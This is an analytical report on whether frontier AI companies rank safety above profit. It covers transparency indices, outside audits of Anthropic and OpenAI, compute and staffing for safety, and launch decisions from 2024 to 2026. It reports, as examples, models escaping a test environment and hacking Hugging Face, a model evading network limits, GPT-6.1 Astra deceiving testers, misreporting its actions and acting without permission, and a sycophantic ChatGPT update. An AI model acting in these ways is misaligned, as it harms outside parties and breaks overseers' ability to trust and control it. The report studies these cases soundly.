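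A company's grade could fall between editions even if the company had changed nothing, because the assessment itself changed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter edition, which covered eight companies. The summer edition added Mistral, a new expert and two indicators, one on military use and one on major safety incidents.

This problem is worse in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. Its 100 indicators cover what a company discloses about how it builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. In the first edition, the highest scores among ten companies ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. By December 2025, 13 companies averaged 40, which Stanford University's *Transparency in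 AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a marked decline from the year before.

Part of the decline comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators for new developments and made several existing ones stricter. The team also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.

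Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* comes closest to a claim about priorities, concluding that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it rather than on industry-wide incentives. The large differences between companies fit that explanation, but companies also face different incentives. A bank that buys a model from IBM may demand documents that a Midjourney user would not, so IBM could disclose more than Midjourney without caring more about openness.

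The two indices can also give different impressions of the same company. The experts on the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic the best grade for information sharing, partly because it publishes the instructions it gives its models. But Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that Anthropic was not among the seven companies that sent the Stanford team a transparency report, so the team had to prepare one for it.

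### What inside access adds

All these scores assume that company documents are truthful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested that assumption at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The report's reasons are that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, the faults Anthropic knows about are unlikely to do much harm, severe hidden faults are unlikely, and safeguards would probably catch many of the rest.

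Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the unpublished version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were unsure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

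The White House audit shows that companies can have good practices they don't disclose. METR's review suggests that practices can also be weaker than a detailed public document makes them appear. Someone scoring only the public version would probably have rated Anthropic's monitoring too highly.

The review was fairly light, and the reviewers saw no internal evidence beyond the report. Anthropic could have removed any passage from the review or stopped its publication, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

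METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. An index based on public documents can record that a company has such a threshold, but its compilers can't easily check whether the company applies it correctly.

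Anthropic could redact any non-public information in this second review, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted. He adds that the redacted material includes an analysis of what might slow AI research down. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but cannot check all of the reasoning behind them.

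The companies and their assessors agreed new terms that autumn:

| Arrangement | What the assessors can see | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | The private report and extensive other data | Any non-public information, though METR can disclose that it did so |
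| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools, and conversations with staff | Information in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding |

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as exceptions. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Most assessors have weaker rights, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

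OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

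Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

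Messages between colleagues are more likely than training data to show why a company cut a test short, so access to them matters a great deal to anyone studying priorities. But Apollo's questions are about what the models might do, and an honest report could find the models safe without explaining why OpenAI released them when it did.

Anthropic's redaction rules reveal something about its priorities. Infobae reports that the company won't publish some safety information because attackers could use it, and some because it is commercially sensitive. The first reason can be a matter of safety and the second is economic, though the exception for model architecture may serve both. Letting METR discuss the redactions makes it harder for the company to use security as an excuse.

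### Whether a high score costs anything

A company shows how it ranks its priorities when it has to give something up, but most of these scores don't record what it gave up. In a hypothetical example, a developer with $40 billion in revenue spends $200 million on outside tests, rewards for finding flaws, and staff who write safety reports, and it scores 80 out of 100. A start-up with $50 million in revenue spends $5 million and scores 50. The start-up has made the bigger sacrifice despite its lower score, because it spent 10% of its revenue and the large developer spent 0.5%.

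The White House audit fits this pattern to some extent. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. But Apple, which is also rich, scored 13%. The forum's members may also have scored well because the pledges were written with companies like them in mind, or because they were among the first to sign.

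Even a small company may score well without sacrificing anything if its product makes the standard easy to meet. A business that sells no images can easily keep a pledge to label them. A company may also score well for doing what the law requires. The AI Safety Index found that five American developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. A company might do that whatever it thought of safety.

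Some indicators do involve a conflict between priorities. One assesses whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. This is the closest the Index comes to measuring how companies rank priorities, but it assesses a written rule rather than a decision. Two others are closer to measuring conduct, because a company that limits military use may have to turn down contracts, and one that keeps a promise to pause may lose customers to rivals.

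Companies have moved in the commercial direction on both military use and pledges to pause. The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, and that all four have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the report as a sign that voluntary safety is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

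These changes are better evidence about priorities than the overall grades, because the companies kept improving their published frameworks while withdrawing promises that could have been far more burdensome to keep. A developer that gives safety some weight, but less than its commercial position, would behave this way. So would one that cares a great deal about safety but believes that pausing achieves little if others continue, or that a democracy's armed forces should have the best AI. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in the same period that it kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and lost a Pentagon contract over them.

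## Compute, staff and time given to safety

Computing power, skilled engineers and time are scarce at a frontier developer, and a company that uses them for safety can't also use them to earn revenue or get ahead of its rivals. The amount it gives to safety is therefore better evidence of its priorities than a published promise, provided outsiders can find out what that amount is.

Computing power is the clearest case because companies ration it. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas, while OpenAI concentrated on improving ChatGPT. Chief research officer Mark Chen disputed this, saying that long-term research still received most of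 the company's computing power. On either account, a safety team at OpenAI competes for computing power with teams whose work brings in revenue.

### OpenAI's pauses and its monitoring bill

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued with smaller ones. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had brought "great cost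 and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount.

A second pause came after an internal research model got past the limits on its network access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other labs applied similar standards.

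OpenAI lost time to the pauses, but they are weak evidence that it put ethics ahead of profit, because a company whose models have just broken into another business has good commercial reasons to stop for two weeks.

OpenAI also began to monitor its models more closely. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If running those models took a tenth of OpenAI's total computing power, monitoring would add only 2% to that total. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for the extra cost.

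In an August interview that thezvi quotes, Sam Altman said OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. "A lot" is too vague to tell whether he meant, say, 2% of the company's computing power or 20%.

### Anthropic's delay and its reassigned engineers

In August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. By the end of November, it had postponed its next model's pre-training, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than OpenAI's pauses are of its own. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that he also promised to extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

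Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because the competition is close. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he estimated the leading American companies to be a few months apart, and Chinese models to be six to twelve months behind American ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over Chinese models.

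During the delay, Anthropic is continuing with smaller research projects and can use spare computing power to serve customers, so it risks its future position more than its current income. Gan's economic model suggests that slowing research is the cheaper way for a lab like Anthropic to increase safety.

Anthropic's earlier delay was much longer. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that withholding the first Claude had set the company back about six months. But Anthropic had no public product in 2022, whereas a week's delay in 2026 could affect a business worth more than a trillion dollars. The lengths of the two delays therefore don't show whether the company has become more or less willing to make sacrifices.

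Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models help build their successors is an experiment. Amodei has proposed that the law require a much longer wait for every developer, starting with 60 to 90 days. Anthropic seems to care about safety but also about losing ground to its rivals, since it would accept 60 days under a common rule but waits only 14 on its own. Economic models of races predict this gap. It could also reflect self-interest, since a common rule would hold back Anthropic's competitors too.

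When Anthropic announced the delay, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reports that the first group came mainly from the pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams. Those teams make models more capable or cheaper to run, so moving their staff has a commercial cost.

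The size of that loss is hard to estimate because it depends on how many technical staff Anthropic has and how long the transfers last. A hundred people would be 10% of a technical staff of 1,000 but only 2.5% of a staff of 4,000. If all 100 went back after six weeks, Anthropic would have given up 600 weeks of work, or about 12 years of one engineer's time, compared with 100 years if they stayed for a year. Moving people out of pre-training also loses less work while pre-training is on hold, so adding the loss from the delay to the loss from the transfers would count some of it twice.

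No rule required these steps. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February, a board member argued for flexible responses rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported. The November delay is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down without a binding pledge, but the company could also choose to end a voluntary delay.

### The superalignment pledge

OpenAI's best-known promise of safety resources shows the risk of relying on announcements. In July 2023, the company set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years.

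Fortune (2024) reported the following May that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that the company was declining its requests for computing power, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote after resigning that the team had been "sailing against the wind".

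By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. A later New Yorker investigation found that the team had received 1–2% of the company's computing power, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

The 20% and 1–2% figures may be shares of different totals. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge would then be 20 units, or 5 a year if the team used them evenly over its four-year plan. If the company's total use grew to 250 units a year, those 5 units would be 2% of it. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving the team a tiny share of its computing power. The refused requests and the decision to close the team after ten months are stronger evidence that OpenAI did not keep its promise.

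The number of safety staff also fell, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. This is one critic's estimate. Because resigning is an employee's decision, the number of these staff OpenAI replaced would be better evidence of the company's priorities than the number who left.

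### When the share falls and the amount grows

A growing company can put more resources into safety while safety becomes a smaller part of what it does. For example, if a developer's total computing power quadrupled in a year and the amount it used for safety grew by less than that, safety's share would fall.

| Use of computing power | Year 1 (units) | Year 2 (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 | 160 |
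| Capability research | 45 | 216 |
| Safety | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |
| Safety's share | 10% | 6% |

A company can truthfully announce that it has more than doubled its computing power for safety even though safety's share of the total has fallen by 40%. Which figure is more useful depends on the work. Testing one model for dangerous knowledge may take about the same computing power however large the company is, so the absolute amount matters more. Monitoring has to grow with the activity it covers, so a falling share could leave some of that activity unmonitored.

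Even when the total amount of safety compute rises, the amount left for safety research can fall. Suppose the company did no monitoring in the first year, and in the second it monitors 80 units of inference, which takes 20% extra compute. Monitoring then uses 16 of the 24 safety units and leaves 8 for safety research, down from 10 in the first year.

Kokotajlo told Mills that the top companies should avoid using their vast computing power to improve their models, which would force a slowdown. He would probably look at a different row of the example, capability research, which grows from 45 units to 216. No plausible increase in safety spending would satisfy someone who thinks that this growth is the danger.

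### Work that is also good for business

A company can call work "safety" even if it would have done the same work for profit. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures make it harder for a criminal to steal a dangerous model, but they also protect a product that was expensive to develop. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into such clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets, which are valuable to competitors.

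Alignment research can also serve commercial goals. Customers want a coding assistant that is honest about whether it finished the job, and OpenAI's honesty training may help provide one. Amodei says safety work also helps with hiring. These benefits make the spending weaker evidence that a company puts safety ahead of profit, though the work is no less useful to the public. Safeguards against biological weapons are better evidence, since most customers would never notice if they were missing.

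Companies are also making safety staff harder to count. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Chen said this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. The change could make OpenAI's models safer, but an engineer who trains a model both to write better code and to stay within its permissions could be counted as either safety or research staff.

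### Research papers and lobbying

Outsiders can easily calculate the share of a company's research papers that concern safety, but that share depends on what the company chooses to publish. A developer with 40 safety projects and 360 capability projects might publish one paper on each safety project and one on each of 40 capability projects. Half of its papers would then be about safety, although only a tenth of its projects are. If it then stopped publishing capability research, the share would rise to 100%, even if its researchers kept doing the same work. Developers have a commercial reason to publish this way, because capability papers help their rivals and safety papers improve their own reputation.

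American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. If a company spent more on fighting safety rules than on meeting them, that would reveal a good deal about its priorities, but the reports don't show which side a company took. They list the bills and issues it lobbied on, so $1 million spent supporting compulsory tests looks the same as $1 million spent opposing them. Support for a rule can also be self-interested. OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies take more precautions without falling behind, which would benefit both safety and any company that already takes such precautions.

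Some statements about safety work group research with public communication and lobbying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks, informing the public about them and advocating regulation. Amodei does not give a figure for this fraction.

### What companies would have to disclose

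To compare companies, an outsider would need to know how much computing power each one uses for safety, what share of its total that is, and how it is split between work that mainly protects the public and work that also improves the product. For staff, they would need the number of full-time equivalents, the teams people came from and how long they stayed. To measure a delay, they would need the date originally planned. Judging by the superalignment case, they would also need to know how much of the computing power that safety teams requested was given to them.

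Companies would also have to use the same definitions. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, hoping to create a common measure of progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the scores are hard to compare between labs, and InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify them because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Safety shares would have the same problems if each company decided what to count.

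Secrecy is another obstacle. A developer that wants to keep its total computing power private might agree to publish only safety's share and the growth in the amount. But a rival could use those two figures to work out how much the total had grown. In the earlier example, the share fell from 10% to 6% while the amount grew 2.4 times, so the total must have quadrupled (2.4 × 10 ÷ 6 = 4). A company could avoid this by letting embedded assessors check the exact figures and publish only a range.

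## Cases in which the reasons conflicted

Accounts of individual decisions sometimes show what a developer does when a safety concern threatens a launch or a contract, which totals for staff and computing power don't. Six cases from 2024 to 2026 left enough of a record to reconstruct the company's options, the reasons for each and, roughly, who chose. In three, a developer went ahead despite doubts or missing information. In two, a developer accepted limits on its business. In the last, OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower progress while preparing to sell shares to the public.

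### GPT-4o's week of safety tests

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT. The launch was the company's first big chance to use its new procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI could keep the date and hurry the tests, postpone the launch, or release an earlier version that the team had already tested. According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished, the testers fitted the whole procedure into one week.

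Economic reasons favoured keeping the release date. There was no legal reason to wait, since no statute required the tests and OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House carried no penalties. The ethical reason for waiting was the danger to people outside the company if the model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Discretionary reasons mattered little, though they favoured publishing the test results for other researchers to use.

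The company's leaders chose the date, but in April executives including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, agreed a fallback plan with a representative of the testing team. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch the earlier version. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

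GPT-4o launched in May. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush, and one complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for further work. The testing team's representative said a week had been enough for testing, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team didn't want to repeat it.

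OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, says that more than 100 outside testers worked with versions of the model between early March and late June. OpenAI therefore tested for much longer than a week, but it launched the model before the outside testers had finished. Some of the later work may have concerned the features it had held back. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

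Both sides agree about the compressed week, so the evidence for it is good, but what it reveals about OpenAI's priorities is less clear. The rules OpenAI set out with the card allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk once safeguards were in place. The fallback plan suggests that the leaders took this minimum requirement seriously. But the plan also meant that if the better model failed a test, they could keep the launch date by releasing an earlier version. The case therefore doesn't show whether they would have given up the date if they had had no earlier version to release.

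### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to give ChatGPT users an update of the same model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of that decision. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. But some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI could launch the update anyway or hold it back because of those impressions.

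Users seemed to like the update, which was an economic reason to launch it, and OpenAI mentions no legal obstacle in its account. The ethical reason to hold it back was the risk to people who rely on ChatGPT for personal advice. OpenAI could have chosen to run a longer trial with volunteers first, but it proposed this only afterwards.

OpenAI launched the update on 24 and 25 April because of positive signals from users. OpenAI does not name the people who made the decision. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

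A change in training was part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Rewarding user approval can teach a model to flatter users without anyone deciding that it should, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer by 8 to 6. If user approval makes up 30% of the reward, the honest answer still wins, by 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

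OpenAI gave a measure of whether people liked the update more weight than some testers' doubts, which isn't quite the same as putting profit ahead of safety. Those testers were mostly worried about tone and style, and they didn't flag sycophancy as such. Even so, OpenAI's choice of what to measure is some evidence of its priorities. At launch, it had no test of whether an update flattered users, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users.

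OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases, even when the numbers look good. The admission is fairly credible because it makes the company look worse. The withdrawal is weak evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice, since the old version was ready to use and the new one was already causing embarrassment. OpenAI mentions no deadline in its account, so we can't tell from it whether commercial pressure made the testers' doubts easier to set aside.

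### Grok 4 without a safety report

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The day before, an earlier version of the chatbot had made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's options had been to launch as planned, wait until it had a safety report to publish, or release a summary of its test results with the model.

Launching Grok 4 early let xAI advertise it as the smartest model in the world. Neither California's nor New York's AI safety law was in force yet, so the legal reasons to publish a safety report were weak. The ethical case was stronger, partly because xAI had promised, along with other developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to disclose what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Giving outsiders more than the promise required, such as reusable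 test materials, would have been discretionary.

It isn't known who decided to launch without a report. Musk presented the model himself. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted that he and his team never mentioned the previous day's episode during the hour-long demonstration. He had separately said that the chatbot was "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix it.

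Researchers at other companies objected. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless". Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who pointed out that even the Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes such documentation. Both men worked for xAI's competitors, but their complaint was easy to check. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and xAI didn't answer Nolan's questions.

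Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions to prevent this, and published the new instructions. Microsoft also found problems when it tested the model, but still sold it to business customers. Its product page, *Grok 4*, warns that the model was less aligned than others Microsoft had evaluated and more likely to produce harmful content.

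xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. In it, xAI identifies biology as the area of highest concern. On a test of practical virology, two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, while human experts scored 22.1%. xAI had added filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. It reported that, with safeguards on, the model answered no more than 1% of harmful requests even when testers tried to trick it, and judged the overall risk to be low.

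These results describe the safeguards that xAI had in August, but don't establish which of them were working on 9 July. xAI either had the biology results before the launch and put the model on sale without telling the public about them, or launched the model before it had the results. Hendrycks' statement makes the first more likely.

Publishing a report would have cost xAI far less than postponing the launch, so leaving it out is better evidence that the company gave little weight to openness than that it gave great weight to profit. xAI did publish a similar document for Grok 4.1 that November, but critics wanted more than documents. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rules xAI published that August would reduce risk very little.

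### Claude Mythos and other models held back

In early 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that many companies would have paid for. Anthropic could sell it to everyone, share it with chosen organisations or keep it for its own staff.

General release of Mythos would have brought in revenue, although a wave of attacks using Claude could also have led to lawsuits and lost customers. Neither the law nor Anthropic's own safety framework required a restriction. In the model's system card, Anthropic states that the decision against general availability "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but worried that Mythos could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without human help. That was an ethical reason to keep the model from attackers, but also to give it to defenders, who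 could repair the flaws first. Anthropic also voluntarily gave participants usage credits, worth $100 million according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

Anthropic's card attributes the decision to the company as a whole. Because of early signs of Mythos's ability, Anthropic had already held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before staff began using the model widely on 24 February. It gave selected partners access on 7 April and put Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, on general sale on 9 June.

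The speed of that change made some people suspicious. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic was selling a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. Fortune (2026) noted that the sale began just over a week after the company filed confidentially for its share offering. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told the magazine that the timing was due to the company's greater confidence in its "safety guardrails".

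One rival explanation is that the restriction was advertising. Low (2026) relays the view that Mythos was a real advance and that Anthropic was right to take it seriously, but that telling people a product is too strong for them is also "clever marketing". Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who see the company's warnings as marketing. The independent developer Willison (2026), however, accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed time to prepare. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws.

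The restriction probably did serve as advertising, but that doesn't explain its form very well. A company that only wanted attention could have announced a waiting list. Anthropic chose partners that maintain important software and limited them to defensive work. It has kept the less protected version restricted long after the publicity faded, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still cites the risks of making such abilities generally available.

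Scarce computing power is a better rival explanation. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so nine weeks without general sales were expensive only if Anthropic had the capacity to serve the customers, which it may not have had. Quartz (2026) reported that subscribers would get Fable 5 at no extra charge only until 22 June, and would then need to buy credits until supply caught up with demand. In April, some users suspected that Anthropic was reducing how much reasoning its existing models did to save capacity. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that the company admitted lowering a default setting but denied that computing limits or Mythos were the reason.

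A shortage of capacity would have meant that the restriction cost Anthropic less money, making it a smaller sacrifice. But it wouldn't explain why Anthropic selected users by their role in cyber defence, because a company that is only short of capacity can raise its prices.

Another limit looks more like an attempt to hold back competitors. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden restriction on its use for AI research, then dropped the restriction a day later (Goldman, 2026). Such a limit could slow the dangerous automation of AI research, but it could also stop rivals from using Anthropic's best public model to catch up. Hiding it made the safety explanation harder to believe, because customers couldn't object to a rule they didn't know about.

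Google and OpenAI also held back models that autumn.

| Model | First users outside the company | Main concern | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | More than 50 organisations working on cyber defence | Attackers could find and exploit software flaws | Fable 5, with more safeguards, after nine weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cyber defenders | Misuse, especially by hackers | Planned, with no date at launch |
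| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Deception and acting without permission | None, but GPT-6.2 followed in November |

Google made a choice similar to Anthropic's. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and offered it first through its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the vetted defenders' access as free of the usual guardrails, so much of the protection depended on whom Google admitted. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen its safeguards.

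Politics may have contributed. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* notes that Google's chief executive had been at the White House a day earlier, where technology leaders signed a voluntary agreement to oversee the risks of their systems. Restricted launches were also becoming normal for the most capable models by then, so Google took less of a risk than Anthropic, which had gone first.

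OpenAI's decision is more revealing in one respect, because the company gave up a planned launch. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. The news came on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, an obvious place to present the model. In tests, the model deceived people more than its predecessor did, sometimes failing to report its actions accurately. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

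But economic reasons favoured a delay too, because customers don't want to delegate work to a model that misreports what it has done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Customers do want that, but OpenAI was willing to delay releasing that improvement. Meanwhile, it kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which the UK AI Security Institute had found more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI therefore enforced a standard for the new model without withdrawing the old one. Withdrawing the old one would have cost it much more than delaying the new one.

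### Anthropic's refusal of military uses

The clearest loss to a developer in these cases came from a customer. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It could have dropped these limits, kept them while hoping to retain the department's other work, or stopped selling to the military.

Economic reasons mostly favoured dropping the limits, since the government is a large customer and could hurt Anthropic even more as an opponent. The law didn't clearly favour either side at the start. The ethical reason for refusing was the harm to people the government might use Claude to watch or attack, though supporters of the department could reply that a democracy's armed forces also have a duty to protect people. A discretionary motive doesn't explain the refusal well, because Anthropic was declining to take part in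 what it saw as harm rather than offering anyone a gift.

*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it. On 28 August 2026, a federal judge found that this unlawfully punished Anthropic for exercising its First Amendment rights. The judge permanently blocked the order. A second case was still before a federal appeals court in Washington in mid-September.

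The AI Safety Index also records the limits and the lost contract, so the evidence for the dispute is good. The details of the ruling are less certain, because they come from Voss's article on a small trade site rather than from the judgment. Voss gives no figure for the lost business and doesn't identify who at Anthropic made the decision. Voss also writes that the court reversed the loss of the contract, but the ruling Voss describes is a ban on retaliation, which wouldn't oblige a department to buy anything.

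The usual alternative explanations are weak here. Refusing two uses saves little computing power and leaves competitors free to take the work. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill among staff and customers who dislike military AI, but it couldn't have counted on that gain to outweigh an order covering the whole federal government. This case supports Amodei's claim that his company has given up revenue for its mission better than the restriction of Mythos does.

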